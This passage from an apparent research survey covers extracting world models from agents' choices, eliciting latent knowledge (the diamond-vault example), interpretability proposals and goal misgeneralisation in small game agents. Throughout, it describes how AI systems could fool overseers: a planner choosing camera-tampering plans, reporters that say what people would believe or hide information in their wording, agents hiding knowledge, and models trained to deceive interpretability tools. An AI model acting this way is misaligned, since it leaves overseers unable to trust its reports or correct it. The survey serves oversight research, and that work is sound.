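An agent with δ = 0.1 may take the worse side of a bet if that side is at least 90% as likely to win as the better one. This happens only at k = 7, where the chances are 51% and 49%. The agent therefore switches at 7 or 8, and the estimate is 0.28 or 0.32.

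The procedure uses only the agent's first action, so the agent never has to play out the bets. Unlike a probe, the procedure needs no access to the activations. Each try adds two sub-goals (returning to s to take a, then landing in s′ or not) and the first action adds one, so N tries correspond to a depth of n = 2N + 1.

### How accurate the extracted model is

With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the bound on the error is about 0.105 at n = 51, which is 25 tries, and 0.033 at n = 501. Greater depth can also compensate for a high failure rate. At n = 501 the bound is only 0.1 for an agent with δ = 0.9, whose success rate may be as low as a tenth of the best possible. The bound is often loose. In the example with P = 0.3 it is 0.097, nearly five times the actual error of 0.02.

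Rare events are a bigger problem. For P = 0.001 and n = 51, the bound is about 0.0067, nearly seven times P itself. The procedure returns an estimate of zero, because an optimal agent bets on no landings in 25 tries whenever P is below about 2.7%. An overseer reading the extracted model could not distinguish a one-in-a-thousand accident from an impossible one. For the bound to guarantee an error of at most a tenth of P, the agent would have to be competent at goals of depth about 222,000. This is a serious limitation for oversight, since many of the outcomes overseers most want to foresee are rare.

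Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states, 5 actions and at most five possible outcomes per action. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount. Using goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the extracted probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. The error fell roughly as n^(−1/2), where n is the greatest depth at which the agents' average failure rate stayed within 0.04. Every agent had a failure rate of 1 on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them, but the extraction still worked well when the average failure rate was low.

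Deeper goals helped little after that. At depth 600 the two errors were 0.155 and 0.031. The remaining error probably reflects gaps in the agents' own knowledge, since 10,000 random steps give only about 100 tries of each action in each state.

The agents in this experiment were model-based, meaning that each learned an explicit model of the environment and planned with it. The procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment fairly tests whether an agent's choices reveal a model it has. The experiment provides no evidence that agents built without an explicit model acquire one anyway, so the argument for that claim depends entirely on the proof.

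### Agents that look only one step ahead

The bound is uninformative at n = 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could do better in that case. They show that the policy of a myopic agent, which is optimal for every goal that it must achieve immediately after its first action, puts no bound on any transition probability.

A myopic agent only has to know which action is best. If one lever opens a door 60% of the time and another opens it 50%, the agent pulls the first, and it would do the same if the figures were 90% and 10%. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choice reveals nothing about them. Longer goals, by contrast, require the agent to compare combinations of outcomes, and those comparisons depend on the size of each probability.

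A myopic agent may still have a world model, but its competence is not evidence of one. Developers who train a system to pursue only immediate outcomes might make long-term scheming less likely, but they can no longer treat the system's competence as a reason to expect that it contains a world model worth extracting.

### What the extraction theorem leaves open

The theorem proves that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it. A vast table listing the right first action for every bet would satisfy the theorem's conditions without any planning. Richens and colleagues make the same point and add that their result doesn't support deeper claims about what an agent knows.

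The theorem also doesn't show that agents have goals of their own. It assumes that the agent pursues whichever goal it is given. An agent that competently followed every instruction would meet the theorem's conditions even if it pursued nothing when left alone. The result therefore can't settle whether training produces goal-directed systems, but it does imply that a system able to pursue many long-term goals has learned a good deal about the consequences of its actions.

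Richens and colleagues suggest that their result could help with safety, because it guarantees that agents capable enough to worry about have an accurate world model. However, the overseer must name the states s and s′ in advance, so the procedure cannot reveal a concept that the overseer lacks. It also needs a separate series of bets for every combination of state, action and outcome. There are 2,000 combinations in the small test environment and an unmanageable number in a realistic one.

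Deception is a harder problem. An agent that hid its knowledge by betting badly would have a high failure rate, so the guarantee would not apply to it. But to measure the failure rate, overseers need to know the best possible chance of success on each goal, which depends on the same probabilities they are trying to learn. They could check some bets by experiment, though probably not those about dangerous actions.

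The theorem concerns the environment's true probabilities, rather than the agent's beliefs about them, because it assumes the agent actually succeeds. Richens and colleagues show that if the agent instead acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. This version is closer to what an overseer wants from a system's latent knowledge, but it assumes that the system has a model and acts on it.

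### Uneven competence, randomness and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent is competent at every goal up to a certain depth, never acts randomly and sees the whole state. Papers from 2026 relax each of these assumptions.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average over the bets and allows random choices. If one side of a bet wins with probability 0.75 and the other with 0.25, an agent whose failure rate on that bet is 0.1 can choose the worse side at most 15% of the time. Most of its choices are therefore informative, and averaging them gives an estimate of P. Because this assumption is weaker, Nayebi's error bound includes a term proportional to the average failure rate, and this term does not shrink as the goals get deeper. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) defines competence separately for each transition,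 because general agents do not perform equally well on all tasks. This suits an overseer who needs a reliable answer about one action and can tolerate ignorance about others.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, keeps the worst-case failure rate but allows the agent to act randomly, provided that δ is below 1/2. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin on every bet would always achieve at least half the best possible chance of success while revealing nothing. The guarantee is also weaker, with the bound on the error rising from 0.105 to about 0.19 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 25 tries.

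Cifuentes also simplifies the bets. The original ones combine a huge number of possible sequences of successes and failures, whereas here the agent only chooses between needing r successes in a row and needing m failures in a row. If P = 0.1, one success (10%) is less likely than 21 straight failures (10.9%) but more likely than 22 (9.8%), so the point at which an optimal agent switches gives an estimate of P. The error in this estimate shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than the original general bound.

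Cifuentes proves that the result extends to hidden states, even if every state looks the same to the agent. Because the goals have no time limit, the agent can carry out the bets by moving at random until it has happened to take action a in state s often enough. It still has to choose the right side at the start, which requires its policy to reflect the true probability. But the goals have to refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to observations, and all observations were identical, an agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying states.

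This is why Nayebi can hold that competence with hidden states does not by itself reveal the transition probabilities. Different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations, and an agent tested only on observations doesn't need to distinguish them. But it does need memory. Suppose a robot saw someone lock a door an hour ago. The door looks the same as before, so the robot will lose bets about whether it can get through unless its internal state still depends on what it saw. Nayebi proves quantitative versions of this claim, showing that if an agent's average failure is low, its memory must separate histories that lead to clearly different predictions.

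The observation-based case is probably more realistic for overseers. Developers train and score systems on what cameras, files or human graders can record, and competence at these tasks guarantees knowledge only of the differences that eventually show up in those records.

### Knowledge of causes

An agent's environment can also change while its goal stays the same. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent needs knowledge of causes to cope with enough such changes.

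Suppose an agent looks at a barometer and decides whether to carry an umbrella. If someone moves the needle to a low reading by hand, an agent that has learned only that low readings go with rain will carry the umbrella unnecessarily. To do well both when the needle is moved and when it is left alone, the agent has to treat the needle as a sign of the weather and not a cause of it.

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that chooses optimally under every mixture of interventions from a broad class, which includes forcing a variable to a fixed value or shifting it by some amount. For almost all decision problems of the type they study, those choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the agent's utility. They again look for switches, varying the mixture (for instance, by forcing rain with probability q) to find the q at which the agent's decision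 changes. If the agent is slightly suboptimal, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing from the graph.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows which intervention has taken place and that its decision does not affect the environment. The second assumption holds for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which doesn't change the weather, and for tasks like classification. It does not hold for a robot or software agent whose actions change the world, so the later result on goals is more relevant to the systems that worry people most.

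The two results also concern different amounts of knowledge. An agent that knows the transition probabilities can predict what each action is likely to lead to, but it may not know which of two simultaneous features of the environment causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

Neither kind of competence is generally enough to answer counterfactual questions about what would have happened to the same individual under another action. Nayebi proves that even exact transition probabilities do not answer them. If half of patients recover with a treatment and half recover without it, the treatment may do nothing for anyone, or it may cure half the patients and harm the other half. An agent could choose perfectly among treatments without having learned which is true, and an overseer could not tell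 from the extracted probabilities whether an action harms particular people.

### Predicting choices in new settings

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, asked how well observers can predict an agent in a new environment after watching it in its training environment. They favour the observers by assuming that the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to an internal causal model, that the observers can measure that utility, and that the model correctly predicts the effect of every decision in the training environment.

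The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. In training, 40% of patients have blood pressure in a certain range. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients taking a second drug that puts everyone in that range. Bellot and colleagues write down two causal models that give the same results for both treatments in training but different results for the new patients. In one model, treatment 1 succeeds for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 succeeds for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The AI's behaviour in training fits either model, so observers cannot tell which treatment it will choose for the new patients.

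Observers can rule out treatment 0 only if treatment 1 does better in every causal model that fits the data. If they know nothing else about a patient, this comes down to a simple test:

P₁(z, success) + P₀(z, failure) > 1.

The first term is the share of training patients on treatment 1 who had the relevant blood pressure z and did well. The second is the share on treatment 0 who had it and did badly. In the example, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Neither term can exceed the share of patients with that blood pressure, so when this share is only 40%, no training results could have made the AI predictable. If 95% of patients had been in the range, with 90% doing well on treatment 1 and 10% on treatment 0, the sum would have been 1.71, and observers could have ruled out treatment 0. Prediction from behaviour therefore works best in situations that were common in training, where people need it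 least.

Watching the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities. But if observers know only that something about certain variables will change, and not how, they cannot rule out any decision. Beliefs about harm and fairness are similarly hard to infer. Behaviour places some limits on how much harm the AI's model attributes to its decisions, but it can never establish whether the AI regards a decision as fair, where fairness means that the outcome would have been equally good if the person had belonged to another group.

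All this assumes that observers know what the AI is maximising. Suppose it has instead learned its own proxy for health. If observers know nothing about how the proxy relates to the measured outcome, training behaviour again rules out nothing. A known correlation helps somewhat. Let Δ be the AI's expected utility from treatment 1 minus that from treatment 0 for the new patients, which can range from −1 to 1. Observers who know the utility exactly can infer from the training data that Δ is at least −0.4. If they know only that the proxy agrees with the measured outcome at least 90% of the time when a patient does well, they can infer only that Δ is at least −0.64.

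Bellot and colleagues attribute the remaining uncertainty to observers not knowing the mechanisms inside the AI. The limits they prove hold even when observers know exactly what results from every decision in the training environment, so watching the AI there for longer would not help.

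## Proposals to oversee a system through its knowledge, and the problem of honest reports

Because behaviour leaves many questions about a system unanswered, several researchers have proposed looking inside it. Most of them hope to avoid depending on the system's goals. If people can read what it knows about the world, they can make the decisions themselves, or at least veto the dangerous ones.

### Studying a model instead of letting it act

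The interpretability researcher Chris Olah has suggested using a trained network as a microscope. Hubinger (2019) describes the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, but warns that the account is his own interpretation of Olah's views. Developers would train a model to predict a large body of data, inspect it to find out what it had learned, and decide for themselves what to do with that knowledge. Nobody would use the model's outputs. In Olah's example, an ordinary user of Google Translate gets a translation, but using the network as a microscope would give people access to everything it has learned about the languages.

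The proposal assumes that training a model only to predict gives it no reason to steer events, and a model whose outputs nobody uses would have few ways to do so anyway. Overseers therefore don't need to work out its goals, but they do need to read out a great deal of its knowledge, because they can use only what they extract.

One objection to microscopes is that agents would be more useful. Olah largely agrees, and he ranks microscopes last among four ways interpretability could help, well behind auditing models before release. But Hubinger thinks a group of developers with excellent tools and a large lead over its rivals might manage with microscopes for quite some time, perhaps long enough to learn how to build safe agents.

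A more basic objection is that any network worth studying contains more than people can understand. Olah hopes for something like reverse compilation, which would turn a network into readable code. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel but would describe the whole network faithfully. He also expected networks to become easier to read as they improved, because weak models lack the capacity to represent concepts properly and use muddled ones instead. But he expected this trend to stop at about human level, after which models would use concepts that are crisp but alien to people. Networks would then become harder to read just as they began to contain knowledge that people lack. Hubinger thinks that overseers with AI assistance might keep up for longer.

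Another reply is that even if nobody ever understands the whole network, people could keep the parts of its world model that they do understand, discard the rest, and act only on what is left. The risk is that they will discard a fact that would have warned them. This approach is more realistic for knowledge of how the world works than for skill at acting in it. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page, but the best play goes far beyond what anyone can explain. Some skill may transfer to people too, since researchers have taught chess grandmasters concepts extracted from the game-playing network AlphaZero.

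Recent work makes reading a network's knowledge look more feasible. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued in 2026 that networks only seemed opaque because researchers had poor tools and misread some early evidence. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. His preliminary estimate for a newer model was about 90%, although Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, cautions that the 1.7% and the 90% are not comparable.

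Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete understanding of a model. He suggests that a neuron that responds to pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Incomplete understanding matters much more to an auditor who has to establish that a model contains no dangerous plan than it does for a microscope, since people using a microscope would use only what they had understood.

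### Answering questions without acting

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" made up of a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts represent their own uncertainty. They intend the system to have no goals in the world, so they would train it to explain what it observes rather than to imitate or please people. Overseers could question the system without reading its activations, but would have to trust its answers.

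Critics can object that a question-answerer is easily turned into an agent, since anyone who keeps asking it which action would best achieve some aim, and keeps carrying out the answers, has built one. They can also object that other developers will keep building agents regardless. Bengio and colleagues answer the second objection by suggesting that a Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for those agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and a simple rule would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold.

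The guardrail depends on the accuracy of the estimate, and no camera or document records harm directly. If the system learned the meaning of "harm" from people's judgments, its estimate might be the probability that people will *judge* the action harmful. A system that explains observations is a better starting point than one that imitates them, because it can attribute the sentence "the bridge is safe" to several possible causes, only one of which is that the bridge is safe. But overseers still have to make sure that the system's answers are based on the right internal variable.

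### Redirecting a search

Unlike the other proposals, the one in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) depends on the system being goal-directed. It assumes that training gives the system a general search process, which can pursue any target it is given, and internal concepts that match human ones, such as "what the user intends". People would find the concept and the search process, then rewire the search to aim at the concept. They would not need to know what the system had been aiming at before.

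Wentworth claims that this would completely remove the danger of a system learning the wrong internal goal. It would not help people choose the right target, however. He would not want to try it on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects that developers would have to repeat the rewiring throughout training, starting while the search is only partly formed. *The pointer resolution problem* raises the worry that the system may have the concept people want, but in a form too imprecise to use as a target.

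Much of the discussion under Wentworth's post is about whether real systems contain such a search. One commenter points out that a model limited to 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. If it compares ten plans, most of the selection happens in whatever process produced those ten, and changing how the model picks the best one may have little effect. Wentworth replies that a general search can work out its own shortcuts. In a maze, for instance, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the target as a guide, wherever the target is.

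Another commenter gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that searches using rules for estimating whether a move is likely to win. Someone who redirected it to maximize its number of pawns could not use those rules and would probably have to recompute its endgame tables. A defender of the proposal answers that a redirected system only has to pursue its new goal well enough, not as well as it pursued the old one. That is reasonable unless the system has to compete with others that nobody has redirected.

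The maze network gives partial support to both sides, since editing its internal marker for the cheese often redirected it, but not always.

### The diamond vault

A less invasive proposal is to leave the search unchanged and check the plans it produces. A predictor forecasts the results of each plan, and overseers reject the plans with bad consequences. They need very little information, perhaps one plain fact per plan, and don't have to judge the system's goals. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), examines what could go wrong.

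The example is a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has a camera and machinery too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system operates the machinery. Its predictor takes the camera's recent footage and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs a video of what the camera would show next. People rate some of these videos, another model learns to predict the ratings, and its planner searches for the actions with the highest predicted rating.

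Some highly rated plans don't protect the diamond at all. One might replace it with a fake, and another might tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has left with the real one. The predicted video looks perfect in either case. But the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its computation to predict correctly that the camera would still show a diamond after the theft. The overseers need this information, which is called latent knowledge.

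More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent sensors. But they don't want to rely on sensors alone, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat them all, and people would be in a permanent arms race with their own security system. They would rather add a reporter, a model trained to read the predictor's activations and answer questions about what the predictor knows, such as "Is the diamond in the room?" If the answer were no, overseers could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

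### Two reporters that give the same answers in training

To train a reporter, people need questions with known answers. Christiano and colleagues first consider letting a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens and easily spot any tampering. People label these cases and train the reporter to match the labels. The hope is that the reporter will also answer correctly when a stronger AI does things that people cannot follow.

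At least two kinds of reporter would match the labels. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every position in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator uses only the predicted video and the actions, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

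Write z for the predictor's activations, v for the predicted video, a for the actions, and h(v, a) for the answer a person would give after seeing both. The two reporters are then

direct translator: D(z) = what z implies about the diamond

human simulator: S(z) = h(v, a).

The people who write the labels have seen the video and the actions, so each label is also h(v, a). The human simulator therefore matches every label by construction. The direct translator matches every true label, as long as the predictor is right. If people label only cases that they judge correctly, both reporters have zero error.

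The following cases are invented for illustration. In each, the question is whether the diamond is in the room. The first four form the training set, and the last arises only once a stronger AI operates the vault.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
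| A trapdoor catches the thief | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | Diamond, with tape visible | No | No | No |
| A plan makes the camera replay old footage, and a thief takes the diamond | Diamond | None (a person would wrongly answer yes) | No | Yes |

Both reporters match all four training labels, so the labels don't lead gradient descent to favor either one. Including an obvious case of tampering doesn't help, because the human simulator predicts that a person would notice the tape.

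The last case becomes likely because the planner searches for it. Suppose the best honest plan leaves a 5% chance of a theft in plain view, and the replay plan leaves no chance of one. If the reporter is the human simulator, the honest plan has a 95% chance of getting a "yes" and the replay plan has a 100% chance, so the planner chooses the replay. If the reporter is the direct translator, the replay plan has no chance of getting a "yes", so the planner chooses the honest plan and keeps the doors locked.

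Labelling errors would wrongly break the tie in favour of the human simulator. Suppose the training set also contained a case where a thief swapped the diamond for a glass copy and the person labelling it was fooled. The human simulator would match all five labels and the direct translator only four.

### Attempts to train the honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a better training method as a game. A "builder" proposes a method, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which the method produces the wrong reporter. The builder can then dispute the scenario or propose another method.

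One idea is to get labels from somebody who knows more than the video shows. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while the observers happen to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and see nothing wrong. A reporter that simulated these observers would now get the label wrong, but one that simulated a more careful observer, who checked all hundred, would get it right. Even this second reporter would miss an attack that relied on physics no person understands.

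AI assistants could teach people the missing physics, which would improve the labels further. The breaker replies that gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with far less computation than any process that people can follow. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold might take much less computation than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the original system, because developers might not use one that needs much more. Within that limit, the assistants may never learn everything the predictor has learned.

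Since better labels are not enough, a builder can try to penalise the human simulator for how it works. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a translator seems to need only a kind of dictionary, so a penalty on complexity might favour the translator. But the dictionary grows with the predictor. If a model of human reasoning has a fixed size c, and translation needs k units for each of the predictor's n variables, the penalty favours the simulator once n exceeds c/k. A penalty on computing time has a similar problem, but Christiano and colleagues find it more promising because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, and because they could not rule out that a clever choice of training cases would make honest translation the faster option.

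In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for new ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. Some contestants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers change with the predictor's activations, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video and actions look the same to a person, whether or not the diamond is safe, while a direct translator distinguishes the two situations.

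A reporter can earn this reward by randomising its answers. It uses the activations as random digits to pick a possible world that a person would consider consistent with the video. For example, if people think that one clean-looking video in ten conceals a theft, it answers "no" for a tenth of clean-looking videos. The answers vary as required, but they don't depend on which videos conceal a theft, so the reporter reports only about a tenth of the concealed thefts.

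Other contestants proposed rewarding a reporter only if its answers helped a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations, since random answers would not help. A dishonest reporter could then hide information in its choice of words. Restricting it to short answers and checking them for consistency would make this harder, but it could still encode information in its answers about details that the video doesn't reveal, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC awarded prizes to proposals that it could defeat only with this counterexample, because the counterexample required a substantial extra assumption about how easily a reporter could encode information.

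Another prize-winning idea relies on continuity. In a hypothetical series of thefts, a screen showing a fake picture goes up in front of the camera faster each time, until the tenth time it goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical, so a direct translator's answers should barely change, while a human simulator switches abruptly from "no" to "yes". Trainers could penalise such jumps between cases where the predictor's activations are close. But if the predictor represents the world as a list of sentences, a small change in its activations, such as inserting "not", can represent a large change in the world, so the penalty could count against the direct translator.

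### What a counterexample proves

Each counterexample shows that one training method isn't guaranteed to work, but another method could still succeed. Most of the counterexamples are also less precise than theorems. Christiano and colleagues fill in only the details that seem to matter, on the understanding that they could make the argument exact if challenged.

Christiano and colleagues hold the breaker to a fairly strict standard. The model must understand the question, its answer must be clearly wrong, and it must know that the answer is wrong. Cases where people might argue about what the model really knew don't count. The usual example is a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Christiano and colleagues think a method that fails in such a simple case probably won't work in real networks, which are messier. This is a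 judgment, and experiments could overturn it.

They study the worst case because a method might work on models that people can still check and then fail on more capable ones with little warning. But when Alignment Research Center announced the contest in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it wrote that the problematic situations "may or may not come up in practice". In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

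Researchers need experiments to establish which reporter gradient descent finds. Ordinary training might naturally produce honest translation, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening, and Christiano and colleagues grant that this is plausible at first sight. To check, researchers need cases like the last row of the table, where they know the answer but the people who labelled the training data could not have known it. One way to create such cases is to plant secrets in test models.

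### The Alignment Research Center's work in 2026

ARC has not published a training method that handles the counterexamples ARC itself has raised, and it now works mostly on an earlier step. *Returning to ARC* (2026), written by Christiano, who returned as executive director that year, describes the current plan. Researchers would explain why a network behaves as it does in training, use the explanations to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and train it so that the predicted behaviour is acceptable.

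The plan depends on two bets. One is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which Christiano thinks very likely. The other is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that if gradient descent can produce a complicated behaviour, a similar search can produce an explanation of it. He gives this less than even odds. Overall, he estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He presents the project as a backup in case more ordinary methods fail. He thinks ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months if the bet is a bad one.

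*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains the technical side. The central rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Under this rule, a tester who finds low error on 100 random inputs cannot conclude that the average error is low, and must derive the average from the weights. ARC has an algorithm that does something like this for simple networks. It starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates the distribution at each layer in turn. For typical random weights, it estimates the network's average output more efficiently than running the network on samples. Trained weights are harder because training adds structure that a calculation for random weights does not account for.

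Cryptography suggests a limit to reading finished networks. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If a network's weights could be scrambled like this, no practical tool could read them. Some entries in the 2022 contest tried to recognise a human simulator by its resemblance to a model of human behaviour, and scrambling would hide that resemblance. ARC's answer is to watch the network throughout training and record each new structure as it appears.

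Mechanistic anomaly detection is the part of the agenda closest to the vault problem. The predictor normally predicts that the camera will show a diamond because it represents the diamond as being in the room. If researchers understood this mechanism, they could notice when the same prediction arose in another way, such as through a hacked camera. They would then not need a reporter or labels for tampering. But the researcher admits that he cannot explain how the method would work, and the method is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC tries to understand why models perform well.

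### How the question of goals comes back

Asking about the diamond is easier than asking about the system's intentions, because the question has a definite answer and people know what would make that answer true. The failure in the vault can also happen without the AI wanting anything. A human simulator can be a function from videos to answers, and the planner can choose the replay plan simply because it gets the highest score.

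However, choosing between the two reporters resembles working out the maze network's goal, because "say what is true" and "say what a person would believe" fit the same training cases. Reading knowledge through a trained reporter therefore replaces a question about the system's goals with a similar but narrower question about the reporter. The reporter may be much simpler than the system, but good behaviour on the training cases still doesn't settle the question. Using a probe instead of a language model doesn't remove the difficulty, because a probe trained on human labels is a very small reporter that may also track what people would believe.

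Goals matter more directly if the predictor has some of its own, because it might then answer honestly only when it believed it was in training. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this possibility aside to concentrate on translating between the predictor's concepts and human ones. In 2021 they could not tell whether translation made up 50% of the remaining difficulty or 5%.

The main attraction of a microscope is that it reads activations directly, without needing the system's cooperation. This advantage weakens if developers also use its readings as a training signal. Olah and his coauthors warned that a model trained to look good when viewed through an interpretability tool may learn to fool the people using it. Overseers would then again be relying on a report that training has shaped to satisfy them.

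## Experiments on goals and planning in small trained agents

Researchers can test some of these arguments on small game-playing agents, because they know exactly how the agents were trained and can inspect their networks afterwards.

### An agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on the game with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. The coin was at the far right of every training level, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies as well as it had before.

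This is goal misgeneralisation and not plain failure, in which the agent would die or get stuck and at worst cause an accident. An agent that keeps its skills can use them to bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. Langosco and colleagues turn this difference into a test. For a recorded sequence of states and actions τ, they compare

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d).

p_agt is the probability of the trajectory τ if it came from an agent pursuing some reward function R, averaged over possible reward functions with prior weights η. It is compared with the probability of τ if it came from some fixed rule d for acting, averaged in the same way. If the agent earns little reward but p_agt is larger than the second probability, the agent is competently pursuing the wrong goal. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's old location was classified as goal-directed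 with probability 0.9999. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had only memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the diagnosis for CoinRun is based on how the behaviour looks.

The agent might have been heading for the wall, for the coin's usual place, or to the right. To find out, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent went through it all 114 times it reached it, so "move right" is the best description. The training method also produces a critic, a component that estimates future reward and helps train the part that chooses actions. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. Someone inferring the agent's goal from its critic would therefore have expected it to stop at the wall.

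The agent may have no goal, only a habit of running right and jumping over things. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) reports evidence for this from an attempt to make CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. With methods based on the agent's internal state, the agent asked for help only after it had made mistakes, and further investigation suggested that this state does not represent the coin at all. If so, the agent never weighed the coin against the end of the level. The agent retrained for the 2023 paper *CoinRun* reached the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent, but better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain the gap. In one level, the retrained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

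More varied training fixes the problem, but it is hard to say in advance how much variety is enough. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization*, spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere. The maze agent needed more variety. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a square region at the top right, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. They also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although nothing in the reward favoured colour over shape.

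### Editing the maze network's target

The network that Mini and colleagues studied came from the same set of maze experiments and had trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps. Besides writing values into the eleven grids that track the cheese, they changed the network's activations by adding or subtracting vectors. They ran the network on a maze with and without the cheese and called the difference in activations the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector in 100 test mazes made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the junction. They made a second vector by comparing a maze with a version whose top-right end reached higher, and adding it made the network more likely to head for the corner.

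Applying both edits at once produced both effects, with no sign that they interfered. This looks more like Millidge's view, in which a network has several separate tendencies, than like a single search procedure with a replaceable target. However, each edit worked in only one direction. Adding the cheese vector did not make the network more likely to go to the cheese, and subtracting the corner vector did not make it less likely to go to the corner.

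The researchers scored how well they could redirect the network to an arbitrary square by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading straight to that square, which made long and short paths comparable. In 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Squares far from the usual route to the top right were the hardest to steer the network to.

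These edits may change what the network perceives rather than its goal. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a simple reflex of approaching nearby cheese would respond similarly to all of these edits. One of the behavioural results also points towards a reflex. The straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese predicted the network's choice even after controlling for the number of steps along the corridors, whereas a system planning its route should choose based on the steps. Mini and colleagues were looking for a target rather than a planner, so they cannot rule out planning, but none of their findings require it.

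### Plans in Sokoban agents

Planning matters more in Sokoban because the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent trained for 250 million moves on 8×8 boards with four boxes. "Model-free" means that nobody gave the agent a model of the game or a procedure for planning. However, its network had a memory laid out like the board, which it updated three times before each move.

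Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They first trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Probes given the agent's memory at a single square did far better than probes given the board itself. When the memory probes' predictions were drawn as arrows, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

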